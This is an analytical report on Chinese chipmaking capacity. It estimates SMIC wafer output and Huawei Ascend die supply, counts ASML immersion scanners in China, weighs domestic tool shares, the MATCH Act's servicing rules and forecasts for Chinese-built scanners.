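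The comparison assumes equal defect densities, but the two chips are made on different processes. KrASIA reports that the latest Ascends are made on N+3. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3's finest wiring needs more masks than N+2's and leaves less room for misalignment, so its defect density is probably higher, at least at first. If defect density were 0.26 on N+3 and 0.14 on N+2, the 950's advantage in computing power per wafer would disappear.

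### From wafer start to finished chip

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about six months to turn a blank wafer into finished dies, and that packaging and module assembly take two more. Tom's Hardware gives 90 to 100 days for TSMC's 7nm processes and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging.

Multipatterning explains some of the difference, but TSMC's original 7nm process also used immersion scanners and was much faster. Tom's Hardware suggests that SMIC may have fewer of the best scanners, so wafers have to wait for them, or that its fabs are less efficient overall. The delay may also slow improvements in yield, because engineers who change an early step can wait months to see the effect on finished dies.

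The lag lowers the annual total only because SMIC's output is growing, so chips finished this year come from wafers started when capacity was smaller. With an eight-month lag, the chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between May 2025 and April 2026. If capacity was at most 45,000 wafers a month during 2025 and then grew steadily towards 60,000 by the end of 2026, it averaged at most 46,000 over those twelve months. Using that average in Grunewald's calculation lowers the result from 9.4 million dies to 7.2 million.

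If SMIC and its packagers needed only five months, about as long as TSMC, the window would run from August 2025 to July 2026. The average would rise to about 48,000, giving 7.6 million dies. Either way, using year-end capacity for the whole year overstates the number of dies in 2026's chips by about a quarter or more.

JP Morgan's own forecasts need a similar adjustment because they count dies at the wafer stage. Some of the 800,000 to 850,000 dies it forecasts for 2026 will go into chips that Huawei finishes in 2027.

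### Whether Huawei has enough dies

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 consists of about 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million 950s. Each chip has two dies, and 80% of packages work, so Huawei needs about 1.1 million 910C dies and 2.7 million of the smaller 950 dies. SMIC could print them all with about 5,500 wafers a month at 0.14 defects per cm², or about 10,700 at 0.26. Any TSMC dies left in Huawei's die bank would reduce both wafer estimates.

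If SMIC could make 46,000 advanced wafers a month, Ascends would get about 17,000 of them under Grunewald's shares, which is more than enough. If it could make only 20,000, Ascends would get 7,500, enough at the lower defect density but not at the higher one. The common view that memory, not logic, limits Huawei's output is therefore fairly safe. It fails only if SMIC's capacity and yield are both near the bottom of the published range, and even then Huawei could cover the 3,200-wafer monthly shortfall by printing fewer phone chips.

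Grunewald's figure of 9.4 million is also a doubtful forecast of what SMIC will print, because Huawei has little reason to pay for millions of dies it has no memory for when it could use the same wafers for phones or leave them to Cambricon. The figure is better read as an estimate of what SMIC could print for Huawei if memory were plentiful.

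## Taking stock of the foreign tools in Chinese fabs

The import freeze, service cut-off and tool removal tests would be easier to apply with an inventory of the foreign tools in Chinese fabs, showing how many there are of each type, where they are and whether they are running. No such inventory seems to be public. Toolmakers' accounts, customs records, export licences and a US congressional inquiry each provide part of this information, but mostly as dollar values rather than machine counts.

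### What five toolmakers sold to China

Five companies account for 80% to 85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment. ASML makes lithography machines, KLA makes measurement and inspection tools, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make much of the equipment that coats, etches and cleans wafers. In their annual reports, the companies disclose their revenue from China but little about which fab bought which tools.

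The House Select Committee on China asked all five for unpublished sales data and reported the results in October 2025. It found that China spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in their 2024 financial years. That was 39% of their worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022, which implies about $23 billion for that year. State-owned companies supplied 69% of the 2024 revenue.

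The $38 billion is approximate. The companies' financial years end in different months, and the committee converted euros and yen at fixed rates. The total includes maintenance as well as new machines, and it seems to cover every fab in China, which would include foreign-owned ones such as Samsung's. It leaves out smaller foreign suppliers, including Nikon and Canon.

Annual sales also don't show how many tools China already had. The committee argues that without these sales, China's production of advanced chips "would grind to a halt". Losing maintenance might eventually do that, but an import freeze alone would not.

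The inquiry found that in 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that were already on an American restricted list, Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion, and the three American firms together sold them $786 million. These sales total about $5 billion, or 13% of the $38 billion.

This 13% greatly understates how much equipment went to companies of concern to Washington, because many were added to the lists only after they had bought it. Only 7% of Lam's Chinese revenue in 2024 came from customers that were on a list at the time, but 59% came from customers that were on one by February 2025. The committee suspects that unlisted companies bought equipment for listed ones. It does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

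Several of the late additions have links to Huawei. Three of them (SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn) were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. This supports Patel and colleagues' view that Huawei buys through a network of separate companies. In October 2024 they estimated that the network's spending that year would be $7.3 billion, 27% more than in 2023, which brings the two-year total to about $13 billion. The 2024 figure is therefore partly a forecast. They thought more than half of the equipment came from American firms.

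### Customs records and licences

Chinese customs records give the value of imported tools by the country that shipped them. According to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34% in 2025, to about $2 billion. Imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion.

China now imports few tools directly from the United States, but Applied Materials, Lam and KLA reported nearly $19 billion of revenue from China in their 2025 financial years. Even adding all imports from Singapore and Malaysia to those from the United States gives only $11.1 billion. Servicing revenue, factories in other countries and mismatched financial years probably explain much of the gap.

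Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, told Nikkei Asia that the rise came mainly from American companies making more of their tools in Southeast Asia. The headline's "via" suggests instead that the tools only pass through the region. Lam's largest factory is in Penang, Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*.

Moving production abroad also had a legal advantage. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues described an etching chamber that Lam could not export to China from its American factories but could legally sell from Malaysia to an advanced Chinese fab, as long as no Americans took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. That December the US government extended its controls to many tools made in Malaysia. A Lam tool from Penang belongs with the American tools in an inventory because it probably depends on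 Lam for parts and software.

Licence records are more specific about the customer. The United States put SMIC on its restricted trade list in December 2020, but told officials to presume denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for processes of 10nm and below, and to judge everything else case by case. The House committee obtained the licensing results for two toolmakers it did not name.

| Applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates | First toolmaker | Second toolmaker |
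|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

The applications date from January 2021 onwards, and the first toolmaker's run to the end of 2024. Officials approved more than half of each toolmaker's applications, and over 80% of those they either approved or denied. These figures do not show that SMIC received 149 machines for its 7nm lines, because one application can cover several affiliates and an approval does not show that the toolmaker delivered anything. The data also did not specify the items, though the committee thought they were very likely not advanced tools.

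American export licences also don't cover most of ASML's sales, because its exports from the Netherlands generally need Dutch permission instead. The licences are therefore a poor source of information about the machines that matter most to SMIC's 7nm process.

### Counting immersion scanners

ASML's China manager said in 2023 that about 1,400 of the company's machines were in the country. People still cite that number, but it is more than three years out of date and includes measurement tools and older "dry" scanners, which print without a film of water and cannot make 7nm-class chips. The Tom's Hardware article that reported it, *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)*, needed a correction because the 600 was ASML's planned yearly capacity for the whole world.

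The House committee's data allow a better estimate. The committee published the share of ASML's immersion scanners that went to China each year, but not the number. ASML shipped about 130 immersion systems in 2025 and expects to ship about as many in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026). The table assumes a total of 130 for each of the earlier years too.

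| Year | China's share of ASML's immersion scanners | Machines, if ASML sold 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | 34 |
| 2023 | 45% | 59 |
| 2024 | 70% | 91 |

This gives a little over 180 machines in three years. The first two rows are probably too high, because ASML's *Annual Report 2024* mentions greater demand for immersion systems that year.

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. DUV stands for deep ultraviolet, the light used in both immersion scanners and many dry ones, but the figure almost certainly counts only immersion scanners, because ASML sold China about 247 lithography machines of all kinds in 2024 alone (59% of the 418 it sold that year). The two estimates of immersion scanners are therefore close, although one covers an extra year.

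There is less evidence for 2025. China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 41% to 33%, but total sales grew, so the value of sales to China fell only from about €8.9 billion to €8.1 billion. If China's purchases of immersion scanners fell in proportion, it bought around 80. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* supports a small decline, since it describes the Chinese DUV business as stronger than expected. The company's worldwide DUV sales fell from 374 machines to 279, but the drop was in dry scanners, and revenue from immersion systems rose.

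China therefore bought roughly 260 immersion scanners from 2021 to 2025, on top of any it already had. Including Nikon's machines would add few to that total, because ASML has 98.7% of the immersion market.

No public source seems to give the number of these scanners at SMIC or CXMT, but we can estimate how many they need. For SMIC's first 7nm fab, SemiAnalysis assumed that a scanner handles 165 layers an hour and that each wafer needs 60 layers. On those assumptions, a scanner running 80% of the time can handle about 1,600 wafers a month, so SMIC would need about 13 scanners for 20,000 advanced wafers a month and 28 for 45,000.

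CXMT makes far more wafers, but with fewer immersion layers on each. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* gives a projection of 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. At that volume, each immersion layer would require almost four scanners. Assuming its memory chips have ten such layers, CXMT would need about 37 scanners.

These are estimates of what each company needs, and either may own more. The throughput is also optimistic, since fabs lose time whenever they change masks or wait for wafers. But even if SMIC's scanners ran at half that speed, 45,000 wafers a month would take only about 57 scanners, less than a quarter of those China bought in five years. Most of the others presumably print memory and older types of logic chips, and some may be idle. If SMIC could move them to its 7nm lines, a ban on new scanners would not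 limit its advanced output for some time.

Whether it could do so depends partly on the model. Many of the recent purchases are ASML's NXT:1980i, which the House committee says can produce 7nm chips, though apparently with lower efficiency and yield than newer models.

### Stockpiles and shared tools

Stockpiling means buying tools before a rule blocks them, whether or not a fab is ready to use them. The Dutch government restricted ASML's three most advanced immersion models in late 2023. China's orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero in 2024, while its orders for the less advanced 1980i nearly tripled. American rules required a licence to send a 1980i to an advanced fab, but a fab that said it made older chips could still buy one.

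Some of that tripling came from buyers who took a 1980i because they could no longer get a 2050i. But China's total purchases of immersion scanners also rose by about half between 2023 and 2024, assuming ASML sold 130 each year.

Some toolmakers told the committee that customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, which let the toolmakers ship Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole 66% increase was stockpiling. The backlog explains less about the 1980i, because Chinese buyers were placing more new orders for it.

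ASML expected China to provide around 20% of its revenue in 2026, down from 29% in 2025, and the share was about 14% in the second quarter. This later decline could mean that buyers had stockpiled enough tools or that their old orders had finally arrived. Chinese fabs were still buying plenty of other equipment. SEMI, the industry's trade association, puts equipment spending in China at $49.3 billion in 2025, just 0.5% below the year before.

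A tool delivered to China may be making chips, sitting in a warehouse, or running in a fab next door to the company that wants it. Sales figures are the same in all three cases. Patel and colleagues wrote that buyers could have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab, restricted or not, but did not estimate how many tools were in storage.

A well-known example of how a restricted fab could use newly imported tools is at SMIC, where an enclosed passage called a wafer bridge joins two buildings. An automated overhead track inside the bridge can carry wafers between them without taking them out of clean-room conditions. One building is on the American restricted list and works on advanced logic. The other could import many tools freely because it officially runs only older processes. A wafer could be printed in the first building, cross the bridge to be etched on a newly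 imported machine, and return.

Patel and colleagues inferred that the buildings share tools, but did not document wafers moving between them. The layout makes such transfers easy, though, and similar pairs exist elsewhere. For example, Pengjin, an unlisted start-up, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic in Huawei's network. Patel and colleagues therefore recommend writing export controls as if all fabs in China were interchangeable.

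That goes a little too far for an estimate of output. Connected buildings should count as one fab, but a scanner in a distant memory plant adds nothing to SMIC's output until someone moves it, installs it and adjusts it to the new process. Tools in storage also add nothing this year. They matter mainly for the import freeze, because they would let output keep growing after foreign sales stopped.

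### How much of the equipment is Chinese?

The Chinese government set a target of 30% domestic tools by 2025. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) cites the China Semiconductor Industry Association as saying the country passed it, with the share rising from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Deloitte China also gives 35%. But Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) puts the share at 23.2% in 2025, up from 8% in 2021, and forecasts 39% in 2030.

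Toolmakers' revenue fits Yole's share better than the 35% figure. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, had sales of 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, or about $5.3 billion for the year at the same pace. AMEC, Piotech (also scaled up from nine months) and ACM Research bring the total to about $8.8 billion, or 18% of SEMI's $49.3 billion. Other Chinese firms would need to have sold about $2.6 billion more to reach Yole's share, and $8.4 billion more to reach 35%. Some of them, such as Huawei's affiliate SiCarrier, publish no sales figures, so 35% can't be ruled out.

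An earlier estimate in the House committee's report also fits Yole's figures better than the association's. It puts Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 14% in 2023, close to a straight line between Yole's two figures. To match the association's series, that share would have had to rise by 11 percentage points in 2024 and another ten in 2025.

The 35% has to be a share of new purchases, although some reports describe it as a share of the equipment in use at Chinese fabs. Suppose fabs held $200 billion of tools at the end of 2024 (an invented figure), a quarter of them Chinese-made. After $49.3 billion of new purchases, the domestic share of all tools could reach 35% only if 76% of those purchases were Chinese-made. The installed base changes much more slowly than the market, and most of it is still foreign.

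The shares vary widely by type of tool. In the next table, the world figures come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and the figures for China come from TrendForce and Tom's Hardware.

| Tool type | Chinese makers' share of world sales, 2024 | Their share in China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 11% | over 40% (all etching) |
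| Thin-film deposition | 7% | over 40% |
| Atomic layer deposition | under 1% | no figure |
| Measurement and inspection | no figure | about 25% |
| Lithography | negligible | about 18% |

The 25% is an interpretation of "255", a misprint, and the 18% for lithography is hard to believe as a share of spending. China bought about €8.1 billion of machines from ASML in 2025. To have 18% of the market, Chinese companies would have needed about €1.8 billion in sales, even ignoring Nikon and Canon. AI Futures Project reports that SMEE, the oldest Chinese maker of lithography machines, has found buyers mostly in packaging, where the patterns are much coarser. The 18% may be a share of machines sold rather than money spent, or it may include packaging tools.

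High shares in etching and deposition reflect real progress. AMEC says fabs around the world had installed more than 8,800 of its process chambers by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). But CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the gains are probably in equipment for older processes. It notes that Naura reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28nm lines. No equivalent figure for the 7nm lines seems to be public.

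Full-year figures for the share of Chinese-made equipment in 2026 are not out yet. The most recent reports, such as Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (September 2026), still use 2025 data. The share may rise quickly because, under an unofficial rule, the government reportedly approves new fab capacity only if at least half of the new equipment is Chinese (van Gerven, 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). The memory maker YMTC has already met this requirement at its third fab in Wuhan.

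### Why half the equipment does not make half the chips

It is easy to assume that a fab with 50% Chinese equipment could make half as many chips without foreign tools. That would be true if each machine made complete chips by itself. In a real fab, every wafer has to go through every step, so the step with the least capacity limits the whole line:

output without foreign tools = the smallest capacity that Chinese tools provide at any step

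The following table shows an invented fab that spends equal amounts on four groups of tools.

| Tools | Share of spending | Chinese share within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 25% | 0% |
| Etching | 25% | 80% |
| Deposition | 25% | 80% |
| Everything else | 25% | 40% |

The average Chinese share is 50%, so this fab would satisfy the government's rule. Without its foreign tools, however, it could not print patterns and would make no chips. If Chinese scanners took over a tenth of the lithography, the fab could make 10% of its former output without foreign tools, although the average Chinese share would rise only from 50% to 52.5%. Raising the Chinese share in etching from 80% to 100% would add twice as much to the average but would not increase the number of chips the fab could make without foreign tools.

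Even the separate shares for each type of tool can mislead, because tools of the same type are not all interchangeable. Advanced processes need atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time, for some of their films. A fab could buy 80% of its deposition tools from Chinese companies and still have no Chinese tool for atomic layer deposition.

Lithography requires a scanner and a machine called a track, which coats the wafer with photoresist before exposure and bakes and develops the photoresist afterwards. Engineers have to match the two machines closely. Tom's Hardware reports that Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for tracks in 2022. The leading Chinese supplier, Kingsemi, has reached the 28nm generation and is working on 14nm. Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners use. The first Chinese immersion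 scanners, which are due at SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, will therefore still need foreign equipment and chemicals.

Like an Ascend chip, a tool sold under a Chinese company's name can contain foreign parts. Those first scanners contain some critical parts from Japan. Kevin Kurland, a former US Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese toolmakers on the American restricted list can replace many of the parts they lost access to with European and Japanese ones. Buying such a tool counts fully towards the 50% rule, even though its maker might be unable to build another without the foreign parts.

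## What Chinese fabs could make if foreign tools lost service or were removed

An import freeze would leave China with the roughly 260 immersion scanners it bought between 2021 and 2025, plus any older ones. The table shows how many scanners each level of output would require at the rate SemiAnalysis assumed for SMIC (about 1,600 wafers a month per scanner) and at half that rate.

| Advanced wafers a month | Origin of the figure | Scanners, full rate | Scanners, half rate |
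|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Nikkei's sources, upper limit for early 2026 | 13 | 25 |
| 80,000 | SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2027 | 51 | 101 |
| 100,000 | Chinese target for 2027 or early 2028 | 63 | 126 |
| 500,000 | Chinese target for 2030 | 316 | 631 |

The existing scanners could cover the first three rows, so a freeze on scanners alone need not stop growth before 2028. They could not cover the 2030 target, even if every memory fab gave up its machines. (The Chinese targets count "relatively advanced" wafers, some of which may need fewer exposures than a 7nm-class wafer.)

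AI Futures Project argues that without good domestic scanners, China can expand 7nm production only through imports, which the Dutch government controls. That is right if existing scanners stay where they are, but China could also move some from CXMT to SMIC. This would produce more logic dies, which Huawei probably has enough of, and less memory, which it lacks. The freeze could therefore slow AI chip production through a memory shortage first.

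Fabs can also get more out of old machines by upgrading them. ASML is still allowed to maintain its scanners in China, but according to Fudzilla it cannot raise their throughput by more than 1% or improve their overlay (how accurately one pattern lands on top of another). But Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have bought replacement or upgraded wafer stages, optical elements and sensors from other suppliers. If upgrades made 260 scanners 10% faster (an invented figure), the gain would equal the output of 26 more machines. A freeze on whole scanners that still let parts through would not prevent such upgrades.

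### What a scanner uses up

How much a service cut-off would matter depends on what a scanner consumes and who else could supply it.

| Need | Main suppliers now | Possible Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Cymer (owned by ASML), Gigaphoton, Coherent | Beijing RSLaser |
| Projection optics | Carl Zeiss SMT | Some elements from third parties |
| Stages, sensors and other spares | ASML and its suppliers | Unauthorised vendors and second-hand parts |
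| Software | ASML | None reported |
| Field engineers | ASML and its contractors | Largely the same people |

The engineers are probably the easiest to replace. ChinaTalk explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit their field engineers in China and toolmakers commonly use local subcontractors. If the companies left, these people would still be in China, and Chinese fabs could hire them at higher pay. But ASML sends some specialists from the Netherlands for harder jobs.

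Parts are a bigger problem, and the light source is the clearest example. An immersion scanner gets its ultraviolet light from an argon fluoride laser, and the three suppliers in the table have more than 80% of the market for these lasers. RSLaser shipped China's first high-power laser of this general type in 2018, but Tom's Hardware describes its current argon fluoride prototype as suited to 90nm and 65nm-class scanners, generations behind what immersion needs. Each exposure requires a set dose of light, so a weaker laser would at best slow the scanner.

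It is also unclear whether a servicing ban on ASML would stop Cymer and Gigaphoton from delivering lasers. In ChinaTalk's view, the wording of the American bill leaves this open, and much would depend on how strictly officials enforced it.

A scanner's performance also depends on its software. Graphien, a pseudonymous writer with decades in the industry, explained in *Lithography* in 2024 that many improvements in overlay came from new correction algorithms, which ASML can send to its machines remotely. Graphien suggested that ASML could use such updates to lower the performance of restricted scanners until they met the export limits, and restore it if the rules changed. A fab might be able to block such an update by disconnecting the scanner, but it would presumably lose later corrections too.

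Servicing of foreign tools in China is already partly restricted. Former ASML chief executive Peter Wennink said the company could service most of its machines in China, but not with export-controlled spare parts of American origin, according to Tom's Hardware. Graphien noted that the Netherlands issues licences for physical goods but not for technical services, so it could block shipments of parts more easily than visits by engineers.

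### How fast output would fall

Predictions differ on how long foreign tools would keep working without service. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the scanners and other advanced tools would be inoperable within a year. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the American bill, estimates that ending service could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete "within a few years". Graphien wrote that immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before they need a part, but that each would eventually become useless without spares.

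None of these predictions comes with failure data, and they are hard to check. In 2024, for example, when the Dutch government seemed about to stop ASML from servicing restricted machines, Tom's Hardware warned in *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* that the scanners might be inoperable by 2025. They kept working, but ASML also kept servicing them, so the prediction was never tested.

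The closest thing to a test of lost service began in October 2022, when new US rules barred American engineers from servicing some machines in China. Fortune (2024) reports that American toolmakers pulled out staff and ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers. By September 2023, SMIC had still made the 7nm-class processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, using American machines it had obtained before the ban. It later developed N+3. If the Financial Times is right, Huawei's yields doubled between early 2024 and early 2025, well after the engineers had left.

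This is good evidence against an immediate collapse, but it is less informative about scanners, for which Chinese substitutes are weakest. The American companies do not make scanners, and Dutch and Japanese engineers stayed. The withdrawal was also incomplete, since until December 2024 American companies could legally supply and service some foreign-made tools as long as no Americans took part. Without figures for the tools' working hours, nobody outside SMIC can tell how much more it would have made with full support.

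The next table shows annual output under each of the competing views. The numbers are all illustrative, and 100% is what the fab would have made with normal service.

| Assumption | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners fail steadily and none works after 12 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Spares last six months, then scanners fail steadily until month 36 | 95% | 60% | 20% |
| Local repair holds output at 80% after a gradual first-year decline | 90% | 80% | 80% |

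Even in the harshest case, the fabs would keep half of their first-year output. The other two cases barely differ until the second year, so early reports that fabs were coping would not show which of them was right.

Ascend production would probably fall later than SMIC's total output. Huawei's estimated 2026 production needs at most about 10,700 wafers a month, under the pessimistic assumption about defects. If SMIC could make 20,000 a month and gave Ascends priority over phone chips, it could lose nearly half of its capacity before Huawei ran short of logic dies. In the harshest case, SMIC would lose that much capacity in five to six months. Dies already in packaging would provide about two more months of finished chips.

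SMIC could also take parts from machines elsewhere. Graphien says the restricted and unrestricted models share most spare parts. If three-quarters of China's 260 or so scanners stopped, the remaining 65 would still be more than the 57 SMIC would need to make 45,000 wafers a month at the slower rate. But stripping old scanners works better for parts that fail occasionally than for parts that wear out with use, such as lasers, because those in a stopped machine may be nearly worn out too. CXMT, whose memory Huawei needs, would compete for the same parts.

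Smuggled parts would slow the decline further. According to AI Futures Project, China's prototype extreme ultraviolet machine reportedly contains parts salvaged from old ASML scanners and others bought through intermediaries. The service cut-off test strictly excludes output that depends on such parts, but in practice a law would cut off only what officials could trace.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act is the main proposal to turn a service cut-off into law, but its servicing clause has weakened since April 2026. The original Senate text from the U.S. Congress called for servicing licences at listed fabs "with a policy of denying such license". The House version had a similar aim, and Rep. Baumgartner's office listed all fabs run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC. A committee draft published within weeks by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would apply a presumption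 of denial to exports to key fabs but require only a licence for servicing.

The June version, Baumgartner's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, kept that distinction. It gave allied governments 240 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible 60-day extension. After that, the United States would have to impose its own licence requirement on servicing by those countries' companies.

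The amendment is not entirely clear about how officials should decide on those licences. Its operative clauses set no presumption of denial for servicing, but a later clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". That requirement comes directly after a clause on exports that includes a presumption of denial, so a strict administration could read it as a near-ban on servicing.

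A licence requirement can also have little effect. American officials approved most of the applications to supply SMIC that the House Select Committee on China examined. A forecast that treats the MATCH Act as a complete service cut-off assumes officials would be much stricter this time.

The bill's progress was uncertain in early December. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) had reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill would probably include it. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the lawmakers who had to agree to that plan. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the negotiated text requires American permission for servicing and gives allies 150 days.

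Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought the proposal was too broad and might be delayed until 2027. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to try to stop it. The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called the bill "extremely unwise".

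Chinese fabs can keep buying tools during the waiting period. If they took 40 immersion scanners a year, half of the estimate for 2025, they would receive about 16 more in 150 days and 33 in 300. At SemiAnalysis's rate, 33 scanners could handle 52,000 wafers a month at 7nm, more than SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC at the end of 2025. Under the June text, officials who used the 60-day extension would have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

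Under that text, the law would expire after five years. If Congress passed it around the end of 2026, it would expire in late 2031 or early 2032.

### China's first immersion scanners

If foreign tools were removed, Chinese fabs would have only scanners built in China. Before 2026, no Chinese company seems to have supplied more than a few trial immersion scanners. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making them. Reuters, citing a single source, then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group.

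Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital. It took in engineering teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports a plan for about five scanners in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, which is low for "mass production" compared with ASML's roughly 130 a year.

DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five systems. Tom's Hardware said deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were still due later in the year. Both say the first machines are for validation, in which a fab runs test wafers to see whether a tool is good enough for production.

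The new scanner can reportedly print 28nm-class patterns in one exposure and reach 7nm through multipatterning. Its makers have not confirmed either claim or published its throughput or overlay error. ASML's best immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour with an overlay error of 2.5nm.

SMIC has been testing the earlier Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025 and aims to put it on a production line from 2027. The Financial Times compared it with the NXT:1950i, an ASML scanner from the late 2000s. Yuliangsheng is thought to have delivered three machines for testing by the end of 2025, though the number is unconfirmed. The SMIC trial is some further evidence, and more meaningful than a laboratory demonstration, because Chinese fabs had long avoided domestic scanners. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its fab.

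### Forecasts of a 7nm-capable scanner

AI Futures Project forecast in June 2026 that Chinese immersion scanners would enter large-scale commercial use at 7nm between 2032 and 2038, with estimates clustering around 2035. It measured how long the industry, or ASML itself, took to get from an early stage to 7nm, then added that time to the year China reached a similar stage.

| Starting stage abroad | Time to 7nm | Matching Chinese stage | Forecast |
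|---|---|---|---|
| First deep ultraviolet research tool, 1988 | 30 years | Founding of SMEE, 2002 | 2032 |
| ASML's first deep ultraviolet scanner, 1991 | 27 years | SMEE's first such scanner, 2011 | 2038 |
| ASML's machines of 2007 | 8 years | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| ASML's machines of 2007 | 11 years | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 2036 |

The third row ends in 2015, when ASML produced the 7nm-capable NXT:1980Di, and the others end in 2018, when TSMC began commercial 7nm production.

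The last two rows are more convincing because they start from an actual Chinese immersion machine. SMEE's history is a weak guide to a project that now draws heavily on engineers from Huawei's network. But the product comparison assumes the Yuliangsheng prototype matches ASML's 2007 technology, and nobody outside the trial has the performance figures to check that. If the prototype is already as good as the NXT:1950i, which ASML shipped in 2009, the estimate becomes 2031 to 2034. If it is closer to ASML's first immersion scanner, from 2004, the estimate becomes 2036 to 2039.

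Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic. In March 2026 he predicted that China would have fully Chinese deep ultraviolet tools by 2030. In *Science & Technology Review*, a group of Chinese academics and equipment executives proposed that by 2030 China should have stable 14nm production on a Chinese-controlled production chain and be running trials of a 7nm line built entirely from domestic tools. AI Futures Project thinks this fits its own forecast, because a trial line in 2030 could lead to large-scale production a few years later. Its disagreement with Patel may partly be about what counts as success, since a fully Chinese scanner can exist before fabs use it in volume.

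AI Futures Project gives several reasons why China could progress faster than the project's simple comparison suggests. Chinese engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked, can take its machines apart, and have recruited former ASML employees. The state will pay for development with no early commercial return. Better AI could also speed up software and simulation, though the project calls the size of this effect a large source of uncertainty.

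However, SMIC and CXMT have less experience of developing new tools with toolmakers than TSMC, Intel and Samsung had. Chinese suppliers of lasers and optics are also behind. A fab that can buy from ASML has little commercial reason to accept a slower, less accurate machine. A strict import freeze or service cut-off would remove that last obstacle, so either policy could speed up development of the Chinese scanner while reducing chip output in the meantime. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC already wants to make its advanced chips entirely on Chinese equipment.

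### A ceiling for Chinese scanners

A forecast for the 2030s leaves open how many chips the first few machines might print before then. An upper limit is fairly easy to calculate:

wafers a year = scanners × wafers exposed per hour × uptime × 8,760 hours ÷ immersion exposures per finished wafer

Uptime is the share of the year in which a scanner is working. The ceiling is based on the assumption that the Chinese scanners work as well as the ASML machines SMIC already has.

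| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers exposed per hour | 165 | SemiAnalysis's assumption for SMIC's ASML scanners |
| Uptime | 80% | Assumed |
| Immersion exposures per 7nm-class wafer | 60 | SemiAnalysis's assumption |
| Good 910C dies per wafer | 32 | 80 die sites and 0.14 defects per cm² |
| Dies per 910C | 2 | Chip design |
| Packaging yield | 80% | Epoch AI's assumption |

One scanner could then handle 165 × 0.8 × 8,760 ÷ 60, or about 19,300 wafers a year. Under the reported plan, five scanners would run throughout 2027 and another 20 would be added during the year. If the 20 arrived at a steady pace, they would run for half the year on average, making the total equivalent to 15 scanners running all year.

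| Scanners working all year | Wafers | Good 910C dies | Finished 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the 2026 machines) | 96,000 | 3.1 million | 1.2 million |
| 15 (average during 2027) | 289,000 | 9.3 million | 3.7 million |
| 25 (all of them, from 2028) | 482,000 | 15.4 million | 6.2 million |

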